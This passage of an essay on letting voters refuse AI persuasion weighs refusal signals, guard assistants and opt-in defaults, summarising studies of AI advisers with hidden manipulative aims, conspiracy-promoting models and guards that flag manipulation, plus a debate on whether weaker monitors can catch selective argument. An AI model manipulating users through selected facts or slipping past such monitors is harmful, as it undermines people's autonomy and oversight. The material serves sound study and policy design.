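Two American groups have proposed related defaults. EPIC, a privacy organisation, released a model chatbot bill with two other groups in early 2026. The bill would stop companies from exploiting chats for targeted advertising and limit the use of chats for profiling. ARI, which works on AI policy, wants chatbots to have a "non-personified" default for users under 18, in which they would consistently identify themselves as non-human. Neither proposal would stop a chatbot from making an argument.

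### The voter's week

Suppose the ballot is due next Tuesday. On Monday, an AI system calling itself "Dana" from the school campaign texts the voter to ask what matters most to them. The informing setting doesn't help, because it controls only the voter's own assistant. A guard on the phone could hide the text even if the campaign ignored every rule.

On Wednesday the voter searches for the exact wording of the measure. An AI-written answer appears above the links, and its first line mentions the leaking roof. On Thursday, with the ballot on the kitchen table, the voter asks their assistant for a summary, which also mentions the roof, along with the deadline.

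On Saturday the voter has coffee with a friend who spent an evening discussing the measure with a chatbot. The friend used to oppose the measure but is now enthusiastic about it, and repeats the chatbot's best arguments.

| Contact | Refusal signal | Informing setting | Guard assistant | Opt-in default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's text | Yes, if campaigns must check a register | No | Yes, if it recognises the text | Yes, if campaigns obey |
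| Search answer | Partly | Only if the search engine offers one | Partly | Partly |
| Assistant's summary | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Friend | No | No | No | No |

The search answer and the summary are only partly covered because a person or software has to decide which sentences are arguments. The waiting period isn't in the table because it doesn't stop any of these contacts. It would matter only if Dana or the assistant tried to get the voter to lift the refusal.

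### Not knowing that it is an AI

The voter can't tell that Dana is an AI, which is a problem for any refusal they have to invoke themselves. This problem may be common. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

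Gallegos and colleagues showed other readers a label attributing the message to an expert AI or to a human policy expert. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Most readers believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much they were persuaded. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one, but the researchers found no such difference by party, education or experience with AI.

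People are much better at recognising an AI in a chat window. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, at least 98% of the 1,500 British participants knew they had talked to a chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label. This probably explains why the label did not reduce persuasion in this study. Opinions moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, but only 6.3 points when participants also learned the chatbot's purpose and instructions.

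A general warning may work about as well as one that also says which side the AI will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Before the conversation, some read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Reading it reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take added no detectable benefit, although that comparison came from the smaller of two experiments.

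The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. This is encouraging, because putting people off AI altogether would be a crude way to protect them. But Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results don't show whether warned people resist bad arguments more than good ones. A warning that halved the effect of both wouldn't help people tell them apart.

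Warnings also leave the person in the conversation. The British participants who learned the chatbot's purpose argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than the control group. They were in a paid study and had to stay for two rounds, so some of them might have left a real campaign's chatbot at once. For someone who wants to avoid the argument, a warning is useful mainly if it comes early enough to let them leave.

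Labels might do more good if software could read them. If disclosure laws required campaigns to mark AI-written texts in a form that phones could recognise, the voter's phone could enforce the refusal by blocking Dana's texts before the voter saw them. A campaign willing to break the law could still leave the mark off.

### When the information is the argument

Even with perfect labels, the assistant's summary would be a problem. The voter wants to know what the money is for, and telling them it would fix a leaking roof also gives them a reason to support the spending.

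A label on the whole answer doesn't separate the two. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that "Sponsored" labels in a shopping chat did not help shoppers notice the AI's persuasion. They may have seen that a product was sponsored without realizing that the chatbot was arguing for it. When the researchers offered shoppers a dollar in place of the product they had chosen, about the same share of each group kept the product, so they didn't obviously regret their choices.

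*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI adviser became more influential when it adapted its argument to a person's circumstances, even though it offered no new evidence and did not seem more trustworthy. The paper recommends that such advisers always show which outcome they are promoting, whose goal it serves, and which personal details shaped the argument. This disclosure might help with a campaign's chatbot, but it would help less with an assistant that had no goal and mentioned the roof only because it was relevant.

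Another approach is to restrict what the AI may use as evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one of four experiments, which together included 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, nearly always a false one, then discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it.

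A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it. It raised belief by 13.6 points in the first case and lowered it by 12.1 in the second. The ordinary version had similar effects, so its safeguards made little difference.

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

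| GPT-4o's instructions | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Share of claims for the theory that were clearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to mislead | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

Part of the improvement came from the model not following instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it started listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Where the model did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, mostly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. A rule against false statements would therefore leave much of the persuasion in place, even for false conclusions.

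Still, the instruction could help people who are willing to listen. In the roof example, the voter needed to know how much better a persuader did with true claims than with false ones. These results measure average shifts in belief rather than how often the AI convinced someone, but they suggest that GPT-4o was hardly more persuasive with true claims than with false ones without the instruction, and more than twice as persuasive with it. A voter who knew that a campaign's chatbot followed such an instruction would have less reason to refuse. But unless someone outside the campaign could check, the voter would have to take the campaign's word for it.

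A company can also build the restriction into the model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points.

None of this separates information from persuasion on the school measure, where an accurate case can be made for either yes or no. An informing setting could at least limit an answer to what the user asked and present the facts in a fixed order, such as the amount, the purpose, the cost to taxpayers and the deadline. The answer would still mention the roof, but the assistant wouldn't choose where to mention it to win a vote.

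### Tests of guard assistants

Guards have been tested more directly than the other four designs. In a study by Wachowiak and colleagues, 120 people consulted an AI adviser on decisions such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the tasks, the adviser secretly pushed a choice that was bad for the person. The guard, a second and weaker AI, watched some of the conversations and sent the person private advice when it detected possible manipulation.

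*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought everyday advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For about half, the screen flagged manipulative wording as it appeared and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool in which an animated dog warned people about things like flattery and bias towards a brand while they planned a trip or researched a presentation.

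| Test | What the researchers measured | Without a guard | With a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | How often the adviser got its hidden choice | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Smith and colleagues | Shift in belief towards the hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | How often people followed the AI's steered recommendations | 71.7% | 53.7% |

The last result is for live warnings alone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tried making people write a response to each warning, and briefing them about manipulation beforehand, but neither clearly helped. The experiment split 150 people among five groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit and doesn't really contradict Orchinik and Rand's much larger study of advance warnings.

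When the adviser in Wachowiak and colleagues' study was honest, people with a guard reached the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. Suppose 100 people use the guard and ten of them have a manipulative adviser. At these rates, the guard would protect three or four of those ten, but would lead seven or eight of the other 90 to reject good advice. If a wrong decision is equally harmful in both cases, the guard does more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is manipulative.

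The guard did worst on the hiring task, where its benefit was too small to be statistically significant and it too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. This is a bad sign for ballot measures, because choosing between yes and no is much more like comparing two candidates than like deciding whether to give a program access to one's files.

People with a guard also rarely used it to refuse. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages that participants wrote after seeing the flags or while able to see them. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% disputed what the AI had said, and only eight messages told it to stop manipulating. A right that takes effect when the user says "stop" might therefore do little, even for people who can see a warning. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves,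 yet the live warnings changed what they did.

All three guards checked for manipulation or a hidden aim, but the voter wants to avoid even an honest case for the measure. A guard built for that would have to flag good arguments, and might well flag many more innocent answers.

Using an AI guard to refuse AI persuasion is also odd, because a guard that advises people not to trust an adviser is itself trying to change what they do. The voter would be refusing persuasion by every AI except the guard, and would have to trust whoever built it.

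### Whether a guard can keep up

In an online discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Suppose an attacker's AI drafts many messages, predicts how the target will react to each, and sends the one that works best. A guarding AI with the same abilities can make the same prediction about the message that arrives and warn the target.

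This kind of attack is realistic, since some of the models Hackenburg and colleagues trained for persuasion worked roughly this way. If Christiano is right, a voter whose guard is much weaker than the campaign's AI may get little protection, and free guards might be weaker than what a rich campaign can buy.

The evidence so far is more encouraging. Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of simulated conversations in which one AI tried to manipulate another. The manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time with no guard, 13.5% with a guard much weaker than itself, and 10.8% with a guard as capable as itself, so the weaker guard gave most of the protection that the stronger one did. But many of these tasks had a better and a worse answer, which makes bad advice easier to spot, and the results don't show how a weak guard would do against a persuader trained to get past it.

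A persuader might also try to persuade an AI agent that guards a person's refusal. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that messages tailored to an AI agent's stated values could shift the views it expressed.

Dai objected that some manipulation might look exactly like a normal conversation. An AI could talk to someone about ethics for months, always choosing, from the things a thoughtful person might say, the one most likely to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. If neither the listener nor their guard knows which arguments about ethics are sound, neither can identify the mistake.

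Christiano replied that the guard could still notice a pattern. One remark that favours the conclusion may be chance, but after several, the guard should suspect that someone is selecting them. He conceded that the guard sees only the remarks the attacker sent, not the ones the attacker rejected. So the guard may be unable to tell a biased selection from an honest conversation in which the reasons really do favour one side, at least where the right answer depends on things that other people know and the guard doesn't.

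The voter's problem is simpler than that of Dai's imagined target. The voter doesn't want to hear a case from a campaign's AI, biased or not, so the guard only needs to recognise when the AI is making one. Dai's objection matters more for people who want to keep discussing difficult questions with an AI and refuse only manipulation.

### Talking people out of their refusal

An assistant that can't argue for the measure may still be able to argue for lifting the refusal. For example, it could truthfully tell the voter that their settings prevent it from giving a complete answer.

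If the assistant asked once a day for permission to persuade, and each request had a 5% chance of success, about 79% of users would have lifted their refusal within 30 days. A waiting period would give people time to reconsider, but a rule against asking would be simpler and would remove most of the problem. The waiting period would then be for people who changed their minds during a conversation, perhaps because an AI companion had hinted that it had something interesting to say.

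The drawback of a three-day wait is that if the voter decides on Sunday to hear the case after all, the wait runs past Tuesday's deadline. CDT (2026), an American digital-rights group, recommends that chatbots offer easy opt-outs and reversible choices, and a choice that takes three days to reverse does not fit that advice well. The wait could apply only to withdrawing a refusal, so that refusing again took effect immediately. It could also be optional, as it is for gamblers who sign up to exclude themselves.

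Opting in has the opposite problem. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent to the use of their data in training an AI, because the data goes on influencing the model. Similarly, a voter who opts in to persuasion on Sunday evening and opts out on Monday morning keeps any opinion the AI persuaded them to adopt.

### The friend who talked to a chatbot

No design covers the friend on Saturday, and trying to make one that does would be a bad idea, because the friend sincerely believes the arguments and the voter said at the start that they would rather talk to people.

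People may also filter what they pass on. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though belief had risen by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale.

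So an AI that misleads one person may not reach many others through them. The posts were imagined, though, and they were about conspiracy theories, which people might be embarrassed to share in public. The result may not apply to claims people aren't embarrassed to repeat to a friend, such as that the school needs a new roof.

A guard could go further by screening friends. Dai considered a guard that modelled what a friend would naturally say and treated anything surprising as a sign that an AI had influenced them. It would flag the voter's friend, who used to oppose the measure. People would then have a reason not to mention changing their minds, and in Dai's view human moral thinking might come to depend more on what the filters let through than on what people thought. Christiano said he would rather have guards look at a message's effects than judge whether its sender had been compromised.

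The two also disagreed more broadly about whether to shield human thinking at all. In 2021 Christiano proposed separating deliberation, in which people work out what they want and believe, from competition for money and power. Competition rewards whichever ideas help people win, whether or not they would endorse those ideas on reflection. If two rivals, Alice and Bob, had AI systems they could trust, the AIs could compete on their behalf and keep them safe. Alice and Bob could take as long as they liked to think, then tell their AIs what to do with whatever the AIs had won.

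Christiano admitted that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side of this line. People need to talk to one another to think well, but rivals can use the same conversations to manipulate them. He listed some possible approaches and expected the result to be messy.

Dai doubted that people would think well without competition. Perhaps good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind, and without that pressure those habits might drift as fashions do. People might also be talked into a bad idea and then have their AIs make it permanent. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation could destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, and he thought people would usually recover from their mistakes eventually. Neither had much evidence for these numbers. Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check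 on people's thinking and that losing it was scary.

Their argument is about the whole future of humanity, but it also applies to a refusal that someone can never withdraw. Christiano's preferred safeguard was to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. A voter who permanently barred every AI from challenging their politics, at whatever age, would be making such a commitment. Letting them withdraw the refusal after a waiting period of a few days avoids this.

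### What people give up

Refusal can also block a correction, as it would for the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. Costello and colleagues used an AI to promote a conspiracy theory, then used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after the correction, to below where it had started. A strict refusal would rule out that second conversation. An exception for correcting plain factual errors would help, but the AI in that study did much of its misleading with true facts, and correcting a misleading impression requires an argument.

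Koralus argues that people who go without AI could lose some of their agency, or ability to act effectively, as life gets more complicated and their competitors use it. This is a good reason to prefer designs that let people refuse persuasion but keep the assistant. A small business owner who refused all AI advice on tax would be at a disadvantage against one who didn't, while a voter who refused only arguments about ballot measures would lose much less.

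Another option is to make the AI less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting AI to human speed and message length removed much of its advantage over debaters. People could use an assistant with these limits, although it would still argue with them, and it would be a nuisance for anyone who wanted a long answer quickly.

### What nobody seems to have tested

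No published study appears to have tested a refusal signal for AI persuasion, a waiting period or an opt-in default. Several experiments have tested guards, but only ones that warn about manipulation. Nobody seems to have tested a guard that blocks or rewrites honest arguments, the kind that would help this voter most with Monday's text.

The informing setting would be the easiest of the others to test. Researchers could randomly assign voters to an ordinary assistant or to one with the setting on, let them ask about a real ballot measure, and then measure how far their opinions moved and how many questions about the measure they could answer correctly. The setting would be working if the voters who used it changed their opinions less but answered at least as many questions correctly. The experiment would also need a group that read the official voter guide, because even a bare list of facts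 may move opinions.

Testing a waiting period would take a longer study, because the period matters only when people try to withdraw a refusal, and most participants might never try. Testing an opt-in default properly would mean changing the default for many ordinary users and counting how many chose to hear arguments. An outside researcher could do this with a purpose-built chatbot, as Kalla did for stealth persuasion, but only the companies that run the popular assistants could test it on people who already rely on those assistants.
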